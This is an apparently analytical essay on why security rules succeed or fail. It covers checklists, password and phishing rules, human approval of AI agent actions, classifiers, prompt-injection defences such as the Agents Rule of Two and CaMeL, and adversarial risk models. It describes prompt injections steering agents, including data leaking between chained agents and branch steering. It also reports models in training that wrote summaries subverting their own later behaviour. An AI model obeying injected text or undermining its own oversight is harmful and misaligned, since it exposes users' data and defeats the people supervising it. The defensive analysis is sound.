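*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every group eventually receives the intervention, but in random order. The specialties still waiting for the checklist served as a comparison, which helps to separate its effect from wider trends.

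Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of those in which the team completed the whole checklist. Across all operations after the checklist was introduced, the rate was 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

The two complication rates imply a third. There were 3,083 operations after the introduction, and teams completed the checklist in 2,263 of them. The remaining 820 must have had a complication rate of about

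$$\frac{0.124 \times 3{,}083 - 0.115 \times 2{,}263}{820} \approx 15\%$$

Patients whose teams skipped some or all of the checklist therefore also did better than patients before it was introduced. Partial use may have helped them, but the mix of patients had also changed. Orthopaedic operations, which had few complications, rose from 33% of the total to 55%. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist. But only five groups switched to the checklist, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from thousands of operations.

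The second trial tested a different checklist and found no effect on deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 118 Brazilian intensive care units into two groups, according to Critical Care Reviews' *CHECKLIST-ICU*. In one group, a nurse read out a checklist on the daily round, the team set goals for each patient, and a nurse followed up on unfinished items every afternoon. Researchers sent the units monthly reports on their performance, as in Michigan.

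Staff used the checklist on about nine weekdays in ten, and it changed what they did. Patients had urinary catheters on 63% of days, compared with 75% in the other units. Staff in the checklist units also rated their teamwork more highly. But 32.9% of patients in the checklist units died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the other units, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The rate of bloodstream infections from central catheters was 8.3 per 1,000 patient-days in both groups.

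In Brazil, then, $c$ was high and $e$ was close to zero, at least for deaths over a few months. One reason is that some of the checklist's 11 targets left little room for improvement. For example, staff in the comparison units already raised the head of the patient's bed on 90% of the days when they should have.

These studies are fairly good evidence that a rule can change behaviour when an organisation supports it, and weaker evidence that the change saves lives. They provide little evidence about memory, since people using a checklist don't have to remember the rule. A programmer who has heard of the Agents Rule of Two and applies it alone lacks the support the Michigan programme provided, such as a cart, monthly figures and a colleague who could stop her. Chromium's version comes closer to that programme, because a security team can refuse a feature that breaks the rule.

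### Rules for passwords

Computer users have had short rules for decades. Two familiar ones are that a password must contain a capital letter, a number and a symbol, and that it must change every few months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) promoted the first in its 2003 guidance. It advised against both in 2017, and the 2025 revision of its standard forbids services that follow it from imposing either.

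Compliance with these rules was nearly perfect, because websites reject passwords that break them, but people complied in predictable ways. NIST gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password" and now chooses "Password1", or "Password1!" if the site also requires a symbol. Attackers know these habits and try such variations early.

Forced password changes had a similar problem. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 old university accounts. For 17% of them, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts.

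So $c$ was almost 1 and $e$ was small. NIST now tells services to require longer passwords and to compare each new one with a list of common and leaked passwords. Users have almost no rules to remember, and the software's check is a much better measure of whether an attacker is likely to guess the password.

### Too much good advice

A sensible rule can still fail because it competes with hundreds of others. *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online* (Reeder, Ion and Consolvo, 2017) asked more than 200 security experts for the three most important things a non-technical person should do. Most of the answers were reasonable, but together they contained 152 different pieces of advice.

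*A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles et al., 2020) reports how 41 professionals and 1,586 ordinary users assessed 374 recommended actions collected from web pages. Users found most of the advice understandable and at least somewhat practical. The professionals judged 89% of the actions effective, but they placed 118 of the actions among the top five things a user should do.

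If each of the 374 actions took ten seconds a day, following them all would take about an hour. People have to ignore most of this advice, and nobody has told them which parts to ignore. A company can end up in the same position by adding good rules one at a time, such as the Agents Rule of Two, then a rule about approved software, then one about customer data. The case for a memorable rule is therefore strongest when an organisation has few rules.

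Training might help people use the rules they have been taught. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) tested this in an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The researchers ran ten fake phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked a link were shown training material, unless they were in the control group.

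Trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Recently completing the hospital's compulsory annual course made no measurable difference. About three-quarters of the people who saw the training page spent a minute or less on it. Employees who completed an interactive version did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

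The bait, which the criminal chooses in a real attack, mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. That 29-point gap is about 17 times the effect of training.

### Approving an agent's actions

Rules for AI agents, including Meta's, usually make an exception for actions that a person approves. In the formula, $e$ is close to 1 because refusing a harmful action stops it. The effectiveness of approval therefore depends almost entirely on whether the person notices that an action is harmful.

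The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask permission before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97%.

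People who read every request carefully may still approve almost all of them. If only one request in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. People evidently read plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

An experiment gives a clearer answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same commands past a classifier built to screen agents' actions, which blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to fill in the full comparison:

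| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check after the classifier would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to be harder for people to catch too, although the numbers are small.

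Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands. They approved about 83% of them early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more requests. Asking less often might help, but judging by these figures, it would not make approval reliable.

The experiment probably understates how careful people can be, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code or data of their own to lose. An engineer whose own database is at stake may check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it makes the classifier and wants customers to let its agents run longer.

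Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But nobody assigned users to one method or the other, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

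If the 13.6% figure is even roughly right for other tasks, the supervision exception greatly weakens Meta's rule. In the earlier example, an email assistant running on Claude Opus 5 had an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If employees had to approve each outgoing message and caught harmful ones at the testers' rate, the expected loss would fall only to $86,400, and the firm would lose some of the staff time it had hoped to save.

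Reviewing plans looks like a better use of people's attention, because there are fewer of them and users engage with them. However, a plan shows only the actions proposed at the start. If the agent later opens a malicious file, a prompt injection can change its behaviour in ways the user did not see when approving the plan.

### What software can enforce

A firm can have software apply a rule instead of asking people to remember it. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing human approval with a classifier as the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps on individual and team plans.

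The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a misguided agent's arguments can't affect its decision. In Anthropic's test, an early version missed 17% of 52 risky actions that the company's agents had attempted in real work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic says the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who was carefully approving every action, though the later experiment suggests that such people are rare.

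People also switch enforcement off, and a rule that constantly interrupts them gives them a reason to. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks disabled. Almost half of the people using it from the command line had written standing approvals for some commands, and most of these were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything.

The false-alarm rate therefore affects safety as well as convenience. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier is a quick filter that would block 8.5% of harmless actions on its own. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags and reduces this to 0.4%. In 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would raise about 17 false alarms, and the two stages together would raise fewer than one. But the second stage also increased the share of risky actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The two-stage version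 is still safer if the filter's extra false alarms would have led enough people to disable the check.

Firms can also take the choice away from individual users by having administrators set the permission mode for the whole organisation, as the health company Garner Health did for its 550 employees. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to take them has to leave the mode or run the command personally. These controls resemble the payment cap, except that the classifier will sometimes misclassify an action. Removing the agent's internet access leaves fewer actions to classify.

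Software can enforce the main part of the Agents Rule of Two far better than the exception. It can check which tools an agent has and refuse to connect one that would give the agent the third property. It can require someone to click "approve" before an email goes out, but it can't ensure that the person has read the email.

A firm that relies on human approval can at least measure how well it works. It could put harmless imitations of dangerous requests into its own employees' queues, as Anthropic's researchers did with the testers and Ho and colleagues did with phishing emails, and count how many the employees refuse. If they refuse 30 out of 200, $c$ is about 15%, and the firm knows that its agents have little effective supervision.

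## How capable adversaries defeat fixed rules

Testing employees with planted requests shows a firm how often they follow a rule, but not whether the rule still gives the right answer once attackers know it. Any rule simple enough for a whole workforce to remember is also easy for a criminal to find out, so it has to work even against people who know it.

Whether knowing a rule helps an adversary defeat it depends mostly on what the rule relies on. Some rules infer safety from a sign that can be faked. If a bank tells its guards to admit anyone in a courier's uniform, a robber who hears about this only has to buy a uniform. Other rules take away the ability to do something. If nobody in the branch can open the vault before nine, a robber who knows about the time lock still can't get into the vault at eight.

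Cryptographers have long insisted that a defence should work even when attackers know how it works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "open design". Two of their other principles explain how to limit what programs and users can do. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions the job needs. Complete mediation means checking every attempt to use a resource.

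Researchers who build defences for AI agents still use this standard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the agent's task and tools and can roughly predict its plan. A defence that works against that attacker should also work against one who knows less.

### The padlock

For years, web users learned to look for a padlock beside the address before typing a password. The padlock meant that the browser had an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to the site. Encryption stops someone on the same café network from reading the password, even though the method is public. But the padlock doesn't show whether whoever runs the site is honest, though many people took it as a sign that they could trust the site.

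To get a padlock, a criminal needs a certificate, a small file that some services issue free and automatically. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, reported in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* that almost a quarter of phishing sites used HTTPS, up from less than 3% a year earlier. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* put the share at 83%, where it had levelled off. Part of the increase came from the general spread of HTTPS rather than deliberate deception, but either way the padlock lost its value as a sign that a site was legitimate.

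A rough calculation shows how much value it lost. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* reports Google's figure that over 95% of the pages people load in Chrome on Windows use HTTPS. If 95% of honest sites and 83% of phishing sites have a padlock, then seeing one multiplies the odds that a site is honest by

$$\frac{P(\text{padlock} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{padlock} \mid \text{phishing})} \approx \frac{0.95}{0.83} \approx 1.14$$

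A visitor who gives a site a 50% chance of being honest should now raise that to 53% on seeing a padlock. In late 2016, the padlock could have raised it to about 93%, if we guess that 40% of honest sites had one.

People went on trusting the browser padlock. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States for Google. Only 11% understood that the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. When shown a picture of an unfamiliar online shop, 74% said they would probably continue with an order if the padlock was there, compared with 50% if there was no icon. A survey may make people think about the icon more than they would while shopping, but the effect is large for an icon that carried so little information.

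Google announced the padlock's removal in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), and Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon that September. One of Google's reasons, quoted by 9to5Google, was that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS".

The same figures suggest why Chrome kept its "Not secure" warning for unencrypted sites. Only 5% of honest sites lack a padlock, compared with 17% of phishing sites, so a missing padlock should lower a 50% chance that a site is honest to about 23%. The warning has become more informative as the padlock has become less so, but the only phishing sites it flags are those whose operators didn't get a free certificate.

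Signs of a trustworthy website have stayed reliable for longer when they are harder to fake. The issuer of an "extended validation" certificate, for example, must check the organisation's legal identity. In early 2021 the security company PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with one, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, so the certificates were genuine.

Certificate lifetime is a newer sign of whether a website is legitimate. In the data for *PhiShark2026* (2026), excluding sites on free hosting, about 93% of phishing sites' certificates were valid for 91 days or less, while 38% of legitimate sites' certificates were valid for more than 180 days. A long-lived certificate is therefore currently decent evidence that a site is legitimate. If browser makers told users to look for one, criminals would have a reason to get them.

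### Spelling mistakes

Another familiar rule is that bad spelling and grammar are marks of fraud. It worked because criminals who didn't speak English needed effort or money to produce fluent text. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that phishers were already polishing their wording as well as adding padlocks. Language models then made it possible to produce fluent writing in any major language with almost no effort or money. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says that current models can produce convincing fakes and that much malicious AI-generated content can't be reliably detected.

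The rule is now dangerous mainly because people also relax when a message is well written. Suppose, with invented figures, that one message in ten is fraudulent, and that obvious mistakes used to appear in 60% of fraudulent messages and 5% of honest ones. A message without mistakes then had about a 4.5% chance of being fraudulent. If criminals use language models and their messages have no more mistakes than anyone else's, the chance is 10%, the same as for any message. Someone who still treats good spelling as reassuring is more than twice as likely to be wrong as before.

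AI has also made professional-looking websites easy to produce. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports that ThreatLabz, a team of security researchers, identified 413,524 AI-generated websites and classified 37,447 of them, about 9%, as malicious. One imitated the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and its hidden page data still contained the branding of the AI tool that built it. Such branding is a useful clue, but it will stop working once criminals learn to delete it.

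Criminals can defeat even a rule that relies on private knowledge, because they can acquire that knowledge. In early 2021, more than a tenth of the email frauds in one category that APWG covers began with a scammer posing as an executive and asking a company's staff for a list of unpaid invoices. The scammer could then write to the customers and tell them to pay into a different account. A customer who trusted any message that named the right supplier and debt would have paid the scammer.

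A firm can replace the warning signs of a fraudulent email with a rule that limits what the email can achieve, such as refusing to change a supplier's bank details until someone has phoned a number already on file. The email alone then can't redirect the money, however convincing it is. Similarly, a passkey is a login credential that works only on the site it was made for, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. The browser enforces this restriction automatically, whereas the phone call still depends on a busy employee making it.

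### Which powers the Agents Rule of Two removes

Filters that scan text for prompt injections also rely on signs, because they judge whether a message is dangerous by its appearance. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study, found that adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time (described in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Willison thought this made a strong case for Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which limits what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

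The rule removes an agent's powers when the designer takes away its access to sensitive systems or its ability to act, but not when the designer takes away untrusted input. In one of Meta's designs, the email assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the firm judges whether a message is safe by who appears to have sent it. Fraudsters often write from accounts they have broken into. Meta's example coding agent filters what it reads by author, and someone using a stolen developer account would get past that filter too. I think removing untrusted input is the weakest of the three ways to comply when outsiders can take over a trusted source.

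Willison objected to Meta's original diagram because it labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change things. He argued that an agent with those two can do harm without seeing any private data, and that adding an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive access" covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without such access may act and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

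This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads customer reviews and can change the prices in an online shop. Someone who counts only private data as sensitive finds two of the three properties and approves it. On Ayzenberg's reading, the price list is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three. Almost any action useful to an attacker will involve an important system, so for agents that read strangers' text, the rule is nearly a ban on touching anything important without supervision. That is good advice, but designers have to decide what is important, and they may disagree.

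Meta presents the rule as a minimum that supplements least privilege without replacing it. It says that complying is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, or false information in its answers. For example, a research assistant with no access to private data and no power to act would comply with the rule, but a web page containing injected instructions could still make it recommend a fraudulent supplier, and the person reading its report might lose money.

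### Memory and chains of agents

Meta counts properties within a session, which works only if untrusted text stays in the session where the agent read it. Many agents keep notes for later sessions. An agent could research suppliers on the open web on Monday, save a summary, and use it on Tuesday while logged in to the firm's accounts. Tuesday's session appears to have only two properties, but it has all three if the summary contains an instruction planted in a web page. One reader who annotated Meta's post asked whether the power to "change state" includes changing the agent's own internal state, and it probably should for an agent with a memory.

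The obvious fix is to mark every note that came from untrusted material and treat any session that reads one as untrusted. The marks spread quickly, though. If 10% of an agent's notes are marked and a session draws on ten notes at random, the chance that at least one is marked is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

New notes from that session need marks too. Eventually the firm must either supervise nearly everything or have someone decide which notes are clean.

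Long tasks create the same difficulty within a single session. When an agent runs out of room for text, it summarises its work and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) concerns the permissions of agents that do this. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models in training had written summaries that deliberately subverted their own later behaviour, which Willison (2026) describes as self-generated prompt injection. A rule to distrust only text from outsiders would have missed these summaries, because the models wrote them themselves.

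Work that passes between agents is also hard to track. If a designer splits a job so that each agent has only two of Meta's properties, the agents together still have all three. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a version of this with three agents, each strongly protected. One read a database, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator correctly treated planted text from the database as data, but then included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent private information to an outsider.

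The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any group of agents that delegate to one another can fail in this way if a single tool returns untrusted data, even when every agent is secure on its own. The properties therefore have to be counted across the whole connected system.

### Planning before reading

Those three agents used CaMeL, a protective design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models and never giving untrusted text to the one that can act.

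Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail from suppliers and send the summary to her manager. The planning model sees only her request and writes a short program that fetches the mail, passes it to a second model to summarise, and sends the summary to the manager. The second model has no tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. An instruction hidden in an email can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter fetched the email.

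Sometimes a step has to use untrusted information. If the employee had asked the assistant to reply to an address from one of the emails, an attacker could have supplied that address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels whenever the program uses a tool, so it can refuse to send private figures to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

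An assistant built like this has all three of Meta's properties, but no single model inside it does. One model reads strangers' mail but can't act, while another decides on the actions without reading that mail. This design is a good answer to the complaint that useful products need all three properties. Its security doesn't depend on hiding how it works from attackers, as Kerckhoffs required.

To make the protection hold between agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL. When one agent calls another, it sends its instructions and its data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. They tested five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each arrangement:

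| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents did so at the boundary between agents. None of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any protection, but this is much weaker evidence of security than the same result for multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model that testers have tried. The argument for multi-CaMeL rests mainly on its design, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

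### The price of separation

A planner without access to the data makes more mistakes. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but a drop of about 14 points is still large.

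Whether it is worth paying depends on how much damage an attack can do. Suppose a firm loses 14 points of task success, one task in 100 meets an attack, and 1.5% of attacks would succeed without the protection, as with Fable 5. Separation then pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than

$$\frac{0.14}{0.01 \times 0.015} \approx 930$$

times the value of a completed task. If an attacker who adapts would succeed half the time, the figure falls to 28. These inputs come partly from different tests and partly from guesswork, but they suggest that an assistant with access to payroll needs separation much more than one that sorts newsletters.

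The tradeoff is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to prepare for screens without viewing them. Foerster and colleagues had the planner include checks, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and a different action for each result. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for simpler agents. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading agent's performance, which means 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, counting a task as done if any of five attempts worked. The first attempt alone succeeded on 31 tasks, or 28%.

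These agents also remain open to what the researchers call branch steering. An attacker can't add a new action to the plan, but can change the screen so that the agent picks the wrong branch, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The agent judges the screen by its appearance, which brings back the problem of signs on a smaller scale. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks on what the agent saw, and attacks got past both. The possible harm depends on the actions already in the plan, so a plan for reading the news has fewer dangerous branches than one for moving money.

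The design can't handle a request such as "do whatever the email from head office says", because the assistant would have to read the email before it could plan. For less extreme cases, designers write policies that relax the restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which lets restricted data out to an approved recipient. It also describes Prudentia, a newer system that plans around the restrictions, and treats permission to trust a piece of data as separate from approval to act on it.

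For example, paying a supplier's invoice needs an endorsement because the amount comes from a document the supplier wrote. If an employee has to endorse every amount by clicking a button, approval fatigue will remove much of the protection. The firm could instead have the software accept an amount automatically when it matches an existing order and the money goes to an account already on file. Someone who forges an invoice then can't choose the amount or the account, even if they have read the policy.

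## How capable adversaries defeat risk models

Before paying for checks on invoices, a firm might want to know how likely it is that someone will send a forged one, but that likelihood depends on the checks. A fraudster who can no longer profit from forged invoices is likely to try something else, so blocking one kind of fraud makes others more probable. If a valve in a power station sticks once in 1,000 uses, by contrast, an engineer can install a second valve without making the first one stick more often.

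Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security used a simple formula:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. SaferAI's cybercrime models multiply more factors but have the same basic form.

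### Two sites and one guard

Suppose a government has two sites, worth 100 and 60, and one guard, who stops any attack on the site where she is standing. In the past, 80% of attacks were on the first site. If that pattern continues, the expected loss per attack is

$$0.2 \times 60 = 12$$

with the guard at the first site, and $0.8 \times 100 = 80$ with the guard at the second. The analyst therefore recommends the first site and predicts a loss of 12. But an attacker who sees the guard there goes to the second site, and the loss is 60. The 80% was an accurate record of how attackers chose before there was a guard to avoid.

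The government can do better by choosing the guard's position at random each day. Let $q$ be the probability that she is at the first site. An attack there costs $100(1-q)$ on average, and an attack on the second site costs $60q$. An attacker who knows $q$ will choose whichever is larger, so the government should make them equal:

$$100(1-q) = 60q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{100}{160} = 62.5\%$$

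The expected loss is then $60 \times 0.625 = 37.5$, whichever site the attacker chooses.

The attacker can know the 62.5% figure without gaining anything from it. As with the key in Kerckhoffs's cipher, only the day's draw has to stay secret. If the attacker can look at both sites before striking, the expected loss rises to

$$0.625 \times 60 + 0.375 \times 100 = 75$$

which is worse than leaving the guard at the first site permanently.

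If attackers didn't adapt and kept to the old 80–20 pattern, randomising would still give a loss of 37.5, compared with 12 for a fixed guard. Let $r$ be the chance that an attacker notices the fixed guard and switches. The fixed guard then has an expected loss of $12 + 48r$, so randomising is better only if $r$ is above about 53%. A probability that high is a reasonable assumption for a professional gang but perhaps not for vandals.

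### Scores that don't show where to spend

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identifies several faults in the formula. It ignores correlations between its three factors, although attackers prefer targets that are both weak and valuable. The scores of separate targets can't be added to get a total risk. The three numbers are also subjective and ambiguous, and the scores can't show how to divide a budget between defences. In the example, the second site scores 12 whether or not the first is guarded, so the score doesn't show that guarding one site endangers the other.

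Cox instead proposes a two-level calculation. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage. The random guard calculation is a small example.

Ignoring the attacker's response can also make a ranking of safeguards wrong, and ranking is supposed to be the safest use of a rough model. In the earlier ransomware example, 60 gangs did $72m of harm a year. Protecting firms' backups prevented $36m of it, and police work that removed a quarter of the gangs prevented $18m. But suppose half of the gangs respond to better backups by stealing files and threatening to publish them, and do as much damage as before. Protecting backups then prevents only $18m, the same as the police work.

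### What the attacker knows

An attacker who reads a risk estimate can change his plans in response. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker reads the ranking and chooses the third attack, because he expects the defender to have prepared for the first two and thinks the last two are probably too difficult. The ranking is therefore wrong because he read it. Another attacker has no idea what will work, so he tries whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking correct, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate, because he would have followed that too.

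Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which would cut the toll of either plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending against B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

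| Defence | Attacker chooses B without checking | Attacker checks B first |
|---|---|---|
| Everything against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes even though both sides began with the same correct probabilities. People who attack AI systems can often test their attacks with little effort, by trying prompts from an ordinary account or practising on a downloaded model.

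By Brown and Cox's numbers, an attacker who can check both of his plans succeeds more often overall than one who can't. He attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds, whereas without checking he always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Brown and Cox nevertheless suggest that well-informed attackers may sometimes be less of a threat, because they give up when they learn that a plan will fail.

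Records of past attacks can mislead too, if they mix attackers of different skill. Brown and Cox give invented figures for successful attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen defences against A. If the new defences pushed everyone to B at these success rates, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%. A developer studying its misuse logs could make the same mistake if it couldn't tell experts from beginners.

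Brown and Cox recommend that defenders list the attack probabilities compatible with what they know, rather than look for a single correct one, and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. This requires fewer guesses about the attacker, but it can still lead to waste if the list includes probabilities based on attackers far more capable than any who exist.

### A model of bioterrorism

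The largest dispute was about a model the Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006 to rank 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by how many people terrorists might kill with them. The model was an event tree with 17 stages, from the terrorists' decision to attack to the point where authorities detect the attack. Experts assigned a probability to each of the terrorists' choices, as nuclear engineers do to the failure of a pump.

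A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the model in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008). Its main objection was that the model took the probabilities of terrorists' choices as inputs when it should have calculated them. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the model would not change the probability that terrorists would choose it. The probabilities also did not account for terrorists observing US actions and reacting to them.

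Five of the committee's members applied this criticism to the attacks of 11 September in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that experts would have thought terrorists unlikely to target the World Trade Center or use planes as weapons, and that multiplying these small probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. That isn't quite a fair test, because such a model adds up the risk from many possible plots, and the total could be large even if each plot's share is small. The better criticism is that terrorists don't choose plots at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plots, of which one would kill 3,000 people and each of the others three. Terrorists who picked at random would kill about six people on average, while terrorists who searched for the deadliest plot would kill 3,000.

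The committee also found mistakes unrelated to adversaries. If terrorists have a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number of attacks is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The model's formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version gave 91. The department had also divided its results by their total, so they showed only relative risk. If a new detector had cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published figures would have changed.

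The reviewers could find the arithmetic mistakes only because someone had written the formulas down, which is some evidence for the auditability that supporters of risk models value. But outsiders could not reproduce the results, because the calculation divided by an undisclosed total. The committee concluded that the model should not be the basis for later assessments. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) responded to a draft of the committee's report with its own technical review.

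### The case for keeping attack probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the use of probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of this risk, and that every probability, whether about a terrorist or a machine, depends on what the analyst knows. They also thought no single method was likely to be enough.

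This defence is partly right. In the two-site example, the analyst could ask experts how likely an attack on each site would be if the guard were at the first site, then ask again for the second. With good answers, the analyst would expect a loss of about 60 with the guard at the first site and 100 with the guard at the second. The error was to use the same attack probabilities for every guard placement. But asking about each placement separately requires many more questions, and to answer them well the experts must work out in their heads what the attacker would do, which a game model makes explicit.

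Ezell also complained that his critics' toy examples didn't show that their own methods would work on a problem of realistic size. The examples are valid as criticism, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, but they don't help an official set priorities among 28 agents. Analysts using game models also need to know what attackers want. If the attackers in the two-site example cared only about the first site, perhaps for its symbolic value, a fixed guard would stop every attack, and randomising would lose 37.5 unnecessarily.

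The critics are right that a fixed attack probability is a poor basis for comparing defences. Their alternative still requires guessing what attackers want and know, though this may be easier than guessing what they will do.

### Security games in use

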